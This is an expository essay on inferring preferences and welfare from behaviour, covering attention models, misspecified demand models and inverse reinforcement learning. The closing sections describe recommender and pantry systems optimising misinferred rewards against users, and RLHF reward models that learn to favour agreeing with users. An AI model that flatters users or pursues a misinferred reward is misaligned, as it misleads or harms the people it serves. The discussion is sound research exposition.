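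In one set of experimental data, a complete ranking would have contained 45 comparisons between pairs of options. Rational choice revealed 63 per cent of these comparisons on average, while the most informative of four standard two-stage models revealed 2 per cent, or about one comparison. With the added assumption that people always consider at least two options, the two-stage models revealed about 20 per cent.

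Rational choice lets us infer more about people's preferences because it assumes that they considered and rejected every option they didn't take. This doesn't make it a better guide to welfare for people who never looked at half the options. The assumption that people consider at least two options is much weaker and often plausible, but it would still mislead us about Maya if she sees only one packet. Offered muesli on the bottom shelf and cornflakes at eye level, she would take the cornflakes, and we would wrongly conclude that she preferred them.

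### Choosing among the models that fit

In *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice*, Akgün and Gerasimou (2026) examined how many explanations fit the same person's choices. They used data from two experiments in which members of an online knitting community chose between patterns. In one, 277 people chose from every menu of two, three or four dresses. Rational choice perfectly fitted the choices of 70 per cent of them. For the other 82, they tried to find every combination of a preference ranking and a pattern of attention that would explain the person's choices.

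The limited-attention model fitted 91 per cent of these people perfectly, but also fitted 37 per cent of simulated people who chose at random. In the other experiment, which used five ponchos and fewer of the possible menus, it fitted every real and simulated person. A perfect fit from such a flexible model is little evidence that anyone chose the way it describes. Standard shortlisting models, in which people first eliminate options by one criterion and then choose by another, fitted fewer than one person in ten but hardly ever fitted random choices.

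The limited-attention model could explain the choices of each dress chooser it fitted with an average of 1,932 combinations of a preference ranking and an account of what the person noticed. Akgün and Gerasimou reduced this to about eight by discarding a combination whenever another had the same ranking but let the person notice more. This removes less disagreement about welfare than one might expect from the size of the reduction, because the rule discards only alternative accounts of what the person noticed and keeps every ranking that fitted before. For a typical dress chooser, up to eight of the 24 possible rankings of four dresses may still fit. For two people, only one combination was left, so the model gave a definite answer.

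Rational choice with a few errors usually gave a single ranking for each person. If all but one of someone's choices are consistent, we can treat that one as a mistake and infer the ranking from the others. Akgün and Gerasimou found that most of these approximate fits were too close to be plausibly explained by random choice, whereas none of the limited-attention fits passed the same test. This is some reason to prefer the simpler model as a description of the knitters, but it doesn't show that the single ranking is right. As long as the muesli stays at eye level, rational choice will fit Maya's purchases perfectly and imply that she likes muesli best, even if she has never seen the granola.

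### Recovering welfare from prices

Prices can also reveal both attention and preferences. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (Patel, 2025) studies people who decide whether to buy a single good. Each person considers the good only if its price is below a personal threshold. The thresholds vary, but everyone has the same income and preferences, and so values the good equally. As the price rises, fewer people consider the good, and those who do buy it until the price reaches their common valuation. If some people would consider the good at any price, the lowest price at which nobody buys it reveals that valuation. Patel can then use purchase data alone to calculate how much each price rise costs people.

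This method is an advance because most earlier ones needed surveys, experiments or the assumption that prices don't affect attention. But it works only if the attention model is true, and purchase data may not be enough to tell whether it is. Patel proves that the attention model can reproduce any data that fit a standard model in which people pay full attention, differ in how much they value the good, and value it the same when their income changes.

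Suppose that 60 out of 100 people buy a good at $4, 40 buy it at $6, and the number of buyers falls steadily to zero at $10. This pattern fits the full-attention model if valuations are spread evenly between $0 and $10. If the price rises from $4 to $6, the 20 people who stop buying valued the good at between $4 and $6, so they lose $1 each on average. The 40 who keep buying lose $2 each. The total loss is $20 + $80 = $100.

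In the attention model, everyone values the good at $10 or more, because some people still buy it at prices just below $10. The 20 people who stop buying no longer consider the good, even though it is worth at least $6 more to them than they used to pay. Together they lose at least $120, which brings the total loss to at least $200. The two models predict the same sales at every price, but compensating people for the price rise would cost a government at least twice as much if the attention model were true.

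Patel shows that when both models fit, the loss is always at least as great under the attention model. Real people probably differ in both attention and valuations, in which case neither figure is right. An economist could report both, but would need other evidence to decide between them.

### What evidence other than choices can add

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which seeing how someone decides could distinguish between opposite goals. Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls rather than folds. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have inferred from his confidence that he has the better hand. She would call in either case. If we could see how she decides, we would know whether she estimates her chances of winning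 from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she calls when those chances are good or poor.

This works only if we interpret the steps of the procedure correctly, and nothing in Alice's brain is labelled "chance of winning", as a variable in a program might be. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that in practice we would watch Alice in other situations, for example when she already knows Bob's cards. But that relies on ordinary assumptions about people, such as that her goal doesn't switch from money to Bob's affection between one hand and the next.

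Most useful evidence is less personal than this. Patel mentions surveys that ask consumers which brands they have heard of. These can show that people who didn't buy a product hadn't rejected it, because they didn't know it existed. Surveys by Chetty and colleagues showed that shoppers knew about the tax but didn't include it when working out what they would pay. Gul and Pesendorfer would exclude such answers from economics, but without them it is harder to justify treating the choices people make without tags that include the tax as mistakes.

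Such evidence doesn't have to be a complete theory of how people choose. The manager could ask Maya, as she leaves with her cornflakes, what was on the bottom shelf. If she has no idea, and says she was sorry that the muesli had sold out, the model in which she merely hates bending is probably wrong. If she saw the muesli and says her back hurts, the model in which she sees only one shelf is wrong. Her answer could be inaccurate, since people forget what they saw and make up reasons afterwards. But the two models imply different answers to the manager's question, even though they predict the same purchase.

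## When an approximate model is good enough for a welfare estimate

Even if what people will pay for something reflects what it is worth to them, an economist's model of demand will be somewhat inaccurate. Whether the inaccuracy matters depends on what we want to estimate with the model.

Imagine a town that runs a ferry to an island. The fare has varied between $4 and $6, and two economists have each fitted a formula to the sales. If p is the fare in dollars and q is the number of crossings sold per week, in thousands, the formulas are:

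- Line: q = 20 − 2p
- Curve: q = 10·exp(−0.2(p − 5))

Each extra dollar on the fare reduces the ferry's sales by 2,000 crossings on the line and by about 18 per cent on the curve. The two predict the same sales at $5 and differ by less than 3 per cent at every fare from $4 to $6.

The council plans to compensate passengers for a fare rise from $5 to $6, so it wants to know how much they would lose. It is also considering closing the ferry, which loses $30,000 a week. A passenger who would still cross at $6 loses $1 per crossing, and one who would pay at most $5.40 loses 40 cents. If we ignore the effect of the fare on what people can afford, these losses add up to the area under the demand curve between $5 and $6. The loss from closure is the area from $5 up to the fare at which nobody would travel.

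| Thousands per week | Line | Curve |
|---|---|---|
| Crossings at $4 | 12.0 | 12.2 |
| Crossings at $6 | 8.0 | 8.2 |
| Loss from a rise to $6 | $9.00 | $9.06 |
| Loss from closure | $25 | $50 |

The council can safely budget about $9,000 a week for compensation with either formula. But it will keep the ferry if it uses the curve and close it if it uses the line, because the loss to passengers estimated from the line is less than the town would save.

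If predicted sales are off by at most 3 per cent at every fare between $5 and $6, the estimated loss from the fare rise is also off by at most 3 per cent, because that loss is the sum of sales over those fares. The loss from closure also depends on sales at fares that nobody has ever paid. At $10, the line predicts no sales and the curve predicts 3,700 crossings. About $41,000 of the $50,000 closure loss estimated from the curve comes from fares above $6.

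### What we recover when we fit a wrong model

More data from the same range of fares would not necessarily help. Suppose the curve is true, but an economist fits a straight line to average sales at $4, $5 and $6. No line passes through all three points, so the economist must choose how to weight them. A line fitted only to $4 and $5 implies that each extra dollar of fare reduces sales by 2,210 crossings, while one fitted only to $5 and $6 implies a reduction of 1,810. The estimated losses from closure are then $22,600 and $27,600, respectively. No amount of extra data at these fares would bring the two estimates together or bring either of them near $50,000.

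Andrews, Chen and Tecchio (2026) explain in *The purpose of an estimator is what it does* that this is a general problem. If a model is correct, the standard ways of fitting it all approach the true value as the data grow, and differ only in precision. If the model is wrong, each approaches its own best-fitting value, because each defines fit differently. Least squares minimises the squared gaps between predicted and actual outcomes. Maximum likelihood maximises the probability of the data under the model. The generalised method of moments matches chosen features of the data, such as average sales at each fare, with weights the economist can choose. When the model is wrong, two sets of weights "simply estimate different things".

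Economists seem to know this. Andrews, Chen and Tecchio found 36 papers in the *American Economic Review* from 2020 to 2024 that used the method of moments or a similar method. In 22 of them, the model had more features to match than adjustable numbers, just as the line had three sales figures to match and two adjustable numbers. Fourteen of those 22 reported no results using the weights that would give the most precise estimates if the model were correct. Some authors said they gave more weight to the features that mattered most for their question. That is reasonable, but it allows a less scrupulous author to try different weights until the result looks right.

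Andrews, Chen and Tecchio show how to measure this freedom with the J-statistic, an old measure of how badly a model fails to match all the features at once, relative to the noise in the data. They consider every estimate whose standard error is at most √(1 + τ²) times the smallest available. In large samples, these estimates fill the range

most precise estimate ± τ × √J × its standard error

Suppose each of the three ferry averages has a standard error of 100 crossings. The most precise estimate of the crossings lost per dollar is then 2,010, with a standard error of 71, and J is about 2.7. If the economist will accept a standard error twice as large, τ is √3, and the range is 2,010 ± 1.73 × 1.64 × 71, or about 1,810 to 2,210. The ends of this range are the slopes of the two lines above.

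The usual test would not reject the straight line at this value of J. In *Discussion*, a commentary on this work, Kaido warns that passing such a test doesn't imply that a model is correct. A small J does at least limit how much the answer can change when the weights change. Andrews, Chen and Tecchio found or calculated J for six papers, three of which had results with √J above 1.96. When √J is that large, an author who can choose any weights could reject any hypothesis at the 5 per cent level, including the true one. This result assumes that the model's errors are about as large as the noise, so it doesn't cover models that are badly wrong.

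The council also can't use it to detect the error in the estimated loss from closure. All the straight lines in the range put that loss far below $50,000 because they are all wrong about high fares in the same way. If the ferry had only ever charged $4 and $6, a line would have fitted the averages perfectly and J would have been zero.

### Conditions for trusting a wrong model

Andrews, Barahona and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Estimation Under Misspecification*, ask when an economist can fit a single incorrect model and use it to answer many questions, such as how strongly sales respond to prices and how much a price change costs consumers.

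They imagine an oracle that knows exactly how the data arose but has to answer every question with one fitted version of the economist's model. They prove that even the oracle can't keep all its errors small unless some version of the model gets the effects of price on sales approximately right. An economist who cares about only some questions needs only the corresponding effects to be right. For the fare rise, these are the effects of fares between $5 and $6. For closure, they also include the effects of higher fares, up to the fare at which sales reach zero. At $9, each extra dollar removes more than twice as many crossings on the line as on the curve.

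The model can be badly wrong about everything else that affects sales, such as the season or people's incomes, but only if the economist estimates the effect of price from price changes that are unrelated to those factors. If ferry fares and sales both rise in summer, for example, higher fares may appear to increase sales. Economists therefore look for an instrument, which is something that changes the price without changing how much people want the good. For the ferry, this might be the price of diesel. But if diesel is also more expensive in summer, and the economist has misjudged how much more people travel then, part of that error will end up in the estimated effect of fares. Subtracting each season's average diesel price from the actual price removes the connection between the instrument and the season.

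Andrews, Barahona and colleagues call the general condition strong exclusion. The economist needs at least as many instruments of this kind as the model has numbers that determine the effect of price, and the average of these instruments must not vary with the season, income or other controls. The economist also can't rely on too many instruments built only from the controls. If a model is nearly right about the effects of price, strong exclusion is necessary for its answers to be nearly right too. It is also sufficient if the instruments affect prices strongly enough. The condition is demanding in practice, and Andrews, Barahona and colleagues know of no published estimates of demand for differentiated products, such as cars or brands of beer, that meet it.

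They tested the condition on simulated sales of 39 beers, based on an existing model of the beer market. The simulated economist estimated the percentage by which a beer's sales fall when its price rises by 1 per cent, using a model that was right about the effects of price but treated all beers of the same brand as equally appealing. With strong exclusion, the estimates remained roughly correct on average however much this simplification mattered. With the usual instruments, they became severely biased as it mattered more, and eventually more biased than estimates from a correct model that ignored the fact that brewers set prices in response to demand.

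When the model was also wrong about the effects of price, strong exclusion stopped helping once the error was large enough. At the largest error tested, neither method did well, and the one with strong exclusion did slightly worse. Strong exclusion also made the estimates noisier, so it isn't worth using when the model is already nearly right about the controls. Careful estimation can therefore protect the $9,000 figure from a mistake about summer, but the council still wouldn't know how many people would pay $10.

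### Bounds instead of a single number

The council could also estimate a range for the loss without choosing a formula. Suppose it knows only that the ferry sells about 10,000 crossings at $5 and 8,000 at $6, and that sales never rise when the fare does. If the fare rises from $5 to $6, passengers lose $1 on each of the 8,000 crossings they still make and at most $1 on each of the 2,000 they give up. The total loss is therefore between $8,000 and $10,000.

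The same facts give a lower bound of $8,000 on the loss from closing the ferry but no upper bound, because a few passengers might value a crossing at thousands of dollars. If a water taxi costs $12 and everyone likes it at least as much as the ferry, nobody would pay more than $12 for the ferry. Passengers then lose at most $10,000 on the first dollar and $8,000 on each of the next six, or $58,000 in total. The council can't decide whether to spend $30,000 a week on the ferry from a range of $8,000 to $58,000. The range would be enough if the ferry needed only $5,000, which is below the lower bound.

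An average can also hide large losses. Suppose 4,500 people share the $9,000 loss from the fare rise, which is $2 each. A fifth of them are islanders, who lose $6 on average, and the rest are visitors, who lose $1 on average. We don't know how much any individual loses. *Welfare at Risk* (Lambros and Melo, 2026) uses group averages like these to bound the losses of the people a policy hurts most. The worst-affected fifth of passengers must lose at least $6 each on average, because the islanders make up a fifth and lose that much. If some visitors lose more than some islanders, the true figure is higher.

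Lambros and Melo acknowledge that the inequality isn't new, but they extend it in two useful ways. One is to start from a level of loss and ask how many people it affects. If visitors are added to the islanders until the average loss falls to $5, the group contains 25 per cent of passengers. The worst-affected people who lose $5 on average therefore make up at least a quarter of the total. The share who each lose $5 or more could be smaller.

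The other extension allows for a change in the population. If the council did its survey in August, islanders may be 30 per cent of passengers by January. The worst-affected quarter would then lose at least $6 on average instead of $5. Lambros and Melo calculate the worst case over all populations within a chosen statistical distance of the one studied. In their simulations, a bound from one population was too optimistic for another, and allowing for a large enough shift corrected the error. Someone still has to choose the distance, and Kaido notes there is no settled way to make such choices.

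These bounds still hold if the mix of passengers changes, but not necessarily if the estimate of each group's loss is wrong. If the council used the line to apply them to closure, the bounds would describe how a $25,000 loss is spread across the population, when the true loss might be $50,000.

### When people don't always choose well

The ferry calculations assumed that passengers know what a crossing is worth to them. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (Manski and Sheshinski, 2023) studies when a planner should restrict the options of people who have stable preferences but sometimes fail to act on them.

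Suppose the council could run only the ferry, run only a bus over a new bridge, or run both and let people choose. Trials show that the ferry would serve 60 per cent of travellers well and the bus 50 per cent. Manski proved in 1997 that if C is the sum of the two shares, here 1.1, the share who do well under free choice can be anything from

max(0, C − 1) to min(C, 1)

So free choice would serve between 10 and 100 per cent of travellers well. The shares who do well with each service add up to 110 per cent, so at least 10 per cent do well with either and can't choose badly. If exactly 10 per cent do well with both, everyone else does well with only one, and the share served well ranges from 10 per cent, if all of those others pick the wrong service, to 100 per cent, if they all pick the right one.

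The council can narrow this range if it knows more about how people choose. Suppose some people choose correctly and the rest pick at random. If 30 per cent do well with both services, then 80 per cent do well with at least one, and free choice beats running only the ferry as long as more than 20 per cent choose correctly. If 48 per cent do well with both, then only 62 per cent do well with at least one, and more than 71 per cent have to choose correctly. A rough estimate of the share who choose correctly may be good enough in the first case but useless in the second.

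It also isn't safe to assume that people who choose better should always have more options. Manski and Sheshinski give an example with three people who live at −0.5, 1 and 2 on a line, and shops at 0.5, 1 and 1.6. Each person's loss is the square of the distance they travel. The table shows the sum of the three people's average losses with all three shops and with only the outer two.

| How well people choose | All three shops | Outer two only |
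|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.89 | 4.22 |
| Moderately well | 2.10 | 1.80 |
| Very well | 1.39 | 1.46 |

The middle shop helps people who choose at random, because it makes the longest trips less likely. When people choose moderately well, the shop draws the two people at the ends away from the shops nearest to them. When they choose very well, it mainly serves the person who lives next to it. A planner who knew everything except how well people choose could therefore pick the wrong policy.

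The welfare loss from mistakes depends on how large they are as well as how often people make them. If 90 per cent of travellers choose the worse service and lose 5 cents each, the average loss across all travellers is 4.5 cents, but if 2 per cent choose it and lose $50 each, the average is $1. Manski and Sheshinski complain that behavioural economists have done much more to document mistakes than to measure the losses they cause.

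A large error in someone's beliefs may also do no harm. One American guideline recommends extra care for women whose predicted chance of developing invasive breast cancer within five years is above 1.7 per cent. If that is the right threshold, a doctor who believes a patient's risk is 10 per cent when it is 3 per cent will still choose the right treatment. A doctor who believes it is 1.6 per cent when it is 1.8 per cent will choose the wrong one, but the patient will lose little because her risk is so close to the threshold.

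Manski and Sheshinski conclude that planners rarely know enough to identify the best policy, and that economists should treat the planner as boundedly rational too. This is a strong objection to economists who claim to have calculated an optimal policy, but a weaker one against a council deciding only whether to run the bus as well as the ferry. If 30 per cent of travellers do well with both, the council only needs to be confident that more than a fifth choose correctly, which it might learn from a modest survey.

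### Checking a particular conclusion

Someone who has to use an approximate model can first check whether the policy lies within the conditions that produced the data. The fare rise to $6 seems to pass, because the ferry has charged that fare before. It might still fail if the extra dollar were a tax that passengers forget until they pay, or if a rival service had opened since the ferry last charged $6. Closing the ferry fails the check, because the welfare loss depends on whether people would pay fares the ferry has never charged.

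The council could fix this by trying higher fares for a few weeks, which would be much more informative than another year of fares between $4 and $6. If sales followed the curve up to $10, the area under it between $5 and $10 would show that the ferry is worth at least $31,600 a week to passengers. That is more than the subsidy, so the council could keep the ferry without knowing what anyone would pay above $10. If sales followed the line instead, they would reach zero at $10, and the loss from closure would be $25,000 a week.

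If a trial is impossible, the council can check whether its ranking of the options stays the same under alternative models. These models have to differ in ways that could change the decision. Three straight lines fitted with different weights would all imply that the ferry should close, but their agreement would not support closing it if demand actually followed the curve. A useful alternative would fit past sales about as well as the line but allow some passengers to value the crossing highly, as people with jobs or relatives on the island probably do.

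The council should also work out whether it needs to know only which fare raises more money or also how much more. Suppose it hopes to raise more by charging $6. The ferry takes $50,000 a week at $5. For a $6 fare, the line predicts $48,000 and the curve about $49,100, so revenue falls in both models. The council can reject the rise as a way of raising money on this evidence, but it can't plan next year's budget on it, because the predicted fall is $2,000 in one model and less than $900 in the other, even though their sales figures differ by less than 3 per cent.

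## What a wrong model of behaviour does to inverse reinforcement learning

The ferry council would use its model of demand to make one decision, whereas a video service or a household robot may use a model of people's choices constantly to decide what to do for them next. One way to build such a model is inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm infers a person's reward function, or what they want, from their behaviour.

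*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows how similar these two methods are, although economists and computer scientists developed them separately. Researchers in both fields assume that people maximise a sum of rewards over time, and they arrive at the same formula for the probability of each choice. Economists have used dynamic discrete choice to estimate that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on petrol would make most citizens of Denmark better off, although past tax rates had varied too little to show this directly. Computer scientists have used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate from 110 million Google Maps trips how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

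Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons for inferring rewards. One is to make a machine imitate an expert, in which case the inferred rewards can be wrong as long as they help the machine perform the task. The other is to find out what someone wants. A wrong reward function is then a failure even if it reproduces everything the person has done. These aims correspond roughly to using a utility function to predict choices and using it to assess welfare.

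### From behaviour to a reward function

The method has five steps:

1. The designer lists the situations that can arise, called states, and the actions available in each. For a video service, a state might be the screen in front of the viewer, and an action might be a click.
2. The designer specifies how each action leads to the next state, and how much less later rewards count. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 tomorrow counts as 9 today.
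3. The algorithm observes the person and estimates their policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state.
4. The designer chooses a behavioural model, a rule for working out what policy a person with a given reward function would follow.
5. The algorithm runs the rule backwards, looking for a reward function that would produce the observed policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't reveal both a person's goals and how the person pursues them, so designers have to supply the fourth step themselves. Most use one of three models. Let Q(s, a) be the total discounted reward a person can expect from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards.

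- Optimality: the person always takes an action with the highest Q.
- Boltzmann rationality: the person takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × Q(s, a)).
- Maximal causal entropy: the person follows the policy with the highest expected total of rewards plus a bonus for unpredictability. The bonus in each state is α × H, where H, the entropy, is larger when the person spreads their choices more evenly.

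The number β measures how consistently people choose the better option. If β is 0, they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best. With two options, A and B, the Boltzmann formula is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q_A − Q_B)))

For a single choice, the third model gives the same formula as Boltzmann rationality, with 1/α in place of β. The two differ over longer sequences because a Boltzmann-rational person evaluates each action as if they would make no mistakes afterwards. All three models describe people as optimal or nearly so, and researchers can detect differences between real human behaviour and data simulated from the models.

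### A video that plays by itself

Suppose a video service repeatedly offers Nadia a choice between two kinds of video, A and B, and she watches A 73 per cent of the time. The odds of A are 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1. A Boltzmann model with β = 1 therefore implies that A is better for her by about 1.

But A starts playing automatically if Nadia does nothing. Suppose this adds 1.5 to the log-odds of A. The videos themselves then contribute 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so B is better for her by 0.5.

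| | Fitted model | Nadia |
|---|---|---|
| Value of A minus value of B | 1 | −0.5 |
| Chooses A with autoplay on | 73% | 73% |
| Chooses A with autoplay off | 73% | 38% |

While autoplay stays on, the fitted model predicts her choices perfectly, and more data would only make the estimate of 1 more precise. A system that maximises the inferred reward would stop offering her a choice and play A every evening. This would be worse for her than autoplay, under which she still watched B about one evening in four.

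The example assumes that autoplay affects Nadia's choices only through her inertia. If she is also glad not to have to decide after a long day, part of the 1.5 belongs in her reward function. We can't tell how much from her choices, for the same reason that we couldn't tell from Maya's purchases whether she hated bending or had failed to notice the muesli.

### Which errors each model tolerates

Skalse and Abate proved in 2023 which errors in a behavioural model are harmless when data are unlimited. They used two standards of harmlessness. The weaker requires the inferred reward function to have the same optimal policies as the true one, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

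| Assumed model | Errors it tolerates under the weaker standard | Errors it tolerates under the stronger standard |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None, and it can fail even when the model is correct |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, provided that people take every action sometimes and the best one most often | A wrong β only |
| Maximal causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong α only |

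The optimality model is fragile because it treats every action a person takes as one of the best available. Since Nadia sometimes watches each kind of video, the model implies that she likes them equally. The Boltzmann model handles this better, but it assumes that people are more likely to choose the better option, and autoplay makes the worse video the more likely choice.

A weaker effect of autoplay would satisfy the condition but could still lead to a bad choice. Suppose Nadia's true values are 1.5 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, and that autoplay adds 1 to A. The algorithm correctly infers that A is best, but gives it a value of 2.5. Now suppose A becomes unreliable, and half of her attempts to play it produce C instead. Trying to play A is then worth 1.25 on average according to the inferred values, which makes it look better than B, but its true average is 0.75, which makes it worse. The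 weaker standard is therefore enough for choosing the best policy in the original setting, but not for choosing a replacement when that policy is no longer available.

Assuming the wrong β doesn't change the order of the inferred values, because it multiplies them all by the same factor. If Nadia's β is 2 but we assume it is 1, we read a log-odds of 1 as a difference in value of 1 when the true difference is 0.5.

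This only holds for one person at a time. Suppose Nadia shares a screen with Leo, autoplay is off, and we can compare their rewards. She prefers B by 1 and has a β of 1, while he prefers A by 0.5 and has a β of 3. Because Leo chooses more consistently, an algorithm that assumes a β of 1 for both will infer that he prefers A by 1.5. It will then play A, even though B gives the higher true total.

### How large the error can become

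None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of how actions lead to new states. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a slightly wrong discount factor is not guaranteed to produce a roughly correct reward function. They had presumed in 2023 that it would.

Skalse and Abate measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. If the algorithm assumes even a slightly wrong discount factor, or is even slightly wrong about how actions lead to new states, it can't guarantee a distance below 0.5. Skalse and Abate call reward functions at that distance nearly orthogonal, which slightly overstates the difference. By their formula, the angle between the functions is 60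 degrees, where 90 would be orthogonal and 180 opposite.

The result arises because rewards that cancel out under the assumed discount factor may not cancel out under the true one. Suppose an algorithm assumes a factor of 0.99. It can't distinguish a reward function from a second one that also adds 990 points for opening a certain video and subtracts 1,000 the next day. Tomorrow's 1,000 points are worth 990 today, so both functions predict the same behaviour. But if the viewer's true factor is 0.98, they are worth only 980. The second function then makes opening the video 10 points more attractive than the first does, which could outweigh everything else the viewer cares about.

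Wrong probabilities have a similar effect. If the assumed chance that a link leads to a good video is 50 per cent, a function that adds 1,000 points for a good video and subtracts 1,000 for a bad one should add nothing on average. If the true chance is 51 per cent, it adds 20 points on average.

Another theorem concerns small errors in the observed policy. For any behavioural model in which small changes in rewards cause only small changes in behaviour, two almost identical policies can come from almost opposite reward functions. If Nadia chose A 50.1 per cent of the time without autoplay, the Boltzmann model with β = 1 would imply that A was better by 0.004. If she chose it 49.9 per cent of the time, the model would imply that B was better by the same amount. Mistaking which was better would leave her almost no worse off if her β really were 1. But if she barely looks at the screen and her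 β is 0.001, the same 50.1 per cent implies that A is better by 4.

These are worst cases. Nobody has a reward function that assigns +990 points today and -1,000 tomorrow, so a designer could exclude such functions from the start. Skalse and Abate accept that this might avoid some of their negative results, but the designer would have to be sure that the person's true reward function was still allowed. A rule against large delayed losses would exclude the function above, but it might also exclude the true reward function of a viewer who stays up late and regrets it in the morning.

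Researchers have also tried to make the behavioural models more accurate. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review models that allow for risk aversion or for hyperbolic discounting, in which people give extra weight to immediate rewards. They also cite experiments from 2021 in which wrong behavioural models led to large errors in the inferred rewards, and more accurate models reduced these errors. So better psychology can help, though the theorems don't guarantee that it will in a particular case.

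### Wrong assumptions about the available options

An algorithm may have a good rule for how people choose but be wrong about which options they are choosing from. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) described a shopper who buys an expensive, flashy packet of peanuts and, like Maya, never notices the other product, a cheaper packet that contains more. A robot that assumed the shopper had compared both would infer that the shopper preferred flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

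Freedman and colleagues used simulations to test what happens when a robot is wrong about which routes a person could have chosen. A simulated person had to cross a grid containing patches of lava to reach a goal, and demonstrated the best route from a limited set. The robot used the Boltzmann model to infer how much the person disliked lava and long journeys, then planned its own route. The researchers measured regret, the reward the robot lost by assuming the wrong set of routes instead of the right one. They ran 24 trials for each kind of error.

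| Routes the robot assumed | Who had the best route | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | Both | 0.04 |
| Too many | Both | −0.04 |
| Partly different ones | Both | −0.001 |
| Too many | Only the robot's assumed set | 0.23 |
| Partly different ones | Only the robot's assumed set | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero for every kind of error, because the robot usually chose an equally good route despite the error. The mean in the last row is high because of a few cases with very high regret, up to 24.7. These can happen when the person's route is the worst in the robot's assumed set. In one example, the person had only two bad routes and chose the one with slightly less lava. The robot's assumed set left out the other bad route and included several shorter ones with less lava. It therefore inferred that the person wanted a long journey through lava, when they wanted the opposite.

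The sets in those trials were random. A separate test used a more realistic bias. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, but the robot assumed that they had also considered staying away from it, and regret was 0.67. Freedman and colleagues suggested assuming too many options rather than too few, and having the robot check with the person when a choice seemed odd. The first suggestion suits their grids better than a supermarket, because the error about peanuts came from assuming that the shopper had seen both packets.

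### Good predictions of behaviour, bad inferences about goals

Steinhardt and Evans explained in 2017 why fitting behaviour closely may not help. An algorithm selects the reward function that best predicts actions, because it can observe actions, and a large error about someone's goals may reduce its accuracy very little. Suppose a person does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 per cent of the days correctly. A model with the right goal could predict all of them, but if it is slightly wrong about when or how the work produces the result, it may do worse than the first model.

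One could object that the details of people's behaviour usually reveal their goals. Someone who studies for an exam reads what is on the syllabus, while someone who studies for pleasure may not. Steinhardt and Evans found this objection reasonable, but warned that modelling the underlying mechanism doesn't always improve predictions. Their example was the language models of the time, which predicted the next word better when they ignored the tree-like structure that linguists find in sentences.

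They also simulated someone who had nine days to write a paper and wrote it on the last. Each day's delay slightly reduced the reward, so a perfectly rational person would have written the paper on the first day or never. After six days, an algorithm that assumed rational choice with some random noise assigned a very high probability to the person not caring about the paper. When the person finally wrote it, the algorithm attributed the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate of how much they cared returned to about where it had started. A second algorithm, which allowed for hyperbolic discounting and so for procrastination, never assigned a high probability to the person not caring.

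*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) gives its name to cases where an algorithm predicts behaviour but its designers want to know about a mental state. Its example is a smart pantry that learns what you eat and orders more of it. The pantry reliably restocks milk. But you can't resist Doritos, so you used to keep only a few small bags in the house. The pantry records that you eat every bag, so it switches to large bags and then orders more of them. Its predictions of your eating improve, while you eat far more Doritos than you want to.

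They compared behavioural data to sonar. A submarine commander knows only how long each sound takes to return, and needs physics to turn those times into distances. Recording more echoes does not remove the need to know the speed of sound in water. Similarly, inferring mental states from behaviour requires a psychological theory of how those states lead to actions.

The same problem arises when an algorithm learns from experts. If it is trained on radiologists' diagnoses, it learns to predict what a radiologist will say, but hospitals would rather know what the radiologist would conclude when alert. Studies suggest that errors may be up to 25 per cent more common at the end of a shift. Kleinberg and colleagues knew of no algorithm that automated medical judgements and accounted for fatigue, and thought developers typically didn't record how long the radiologist had been working.

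The pantry is a harder case than the radiologist, because a radiologist can be right or wrong about a tumour. By preferences, Kleinberg and colleagues mean what people would choose if they deliberated more. This is close to preference purification and faces the problem Joe raised in the cafeteria. If you sometimes think on reflection that life is too short for small bags, there may be no single deliberate preference for the pantry to infer.

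### Learning from people's ratings

Developers of language models often infer rewards from ratings instead of everyday behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model to their judgements with the same Boltzmann formula we used for Nadia's videos. They then train the language model to produce answers with high inferred rewards.

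Mistakes that raters share don't cancel out the way random ones tend to. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters' working conditions can shift their judgements in a consistent direction on some kinds of question, and that the reward model will probably learn this shift. Adding more raters who work in the same conditions would not correct it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examines the case where raters favour answers that agree with the user. The reward model then gives such answers higher scores too, and training can make the language model agree with users more than before.

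Reward models can also acquire biases that most people don't share. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared answers that differed in a single feature, such as wordiness. The reward models' predictions differed from the human majority's preference in 39.4 per cent of the comparisons. On average, the features correlated at 0.36 with the models' predictions and −0.12 with people's preferences.

Recent research covers three ways the usual assumptions about raters and users can fail: raters may be wrong about the machine, their judgements may be biased, and users may still be discovering what they like.

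#### Mistaken beliefs about the machine

A rater may prefer one action to another because of what they expect the machine to do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. A rater who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the cliff road. If the car then learns to take that road but drives badly, it may go over the edge.

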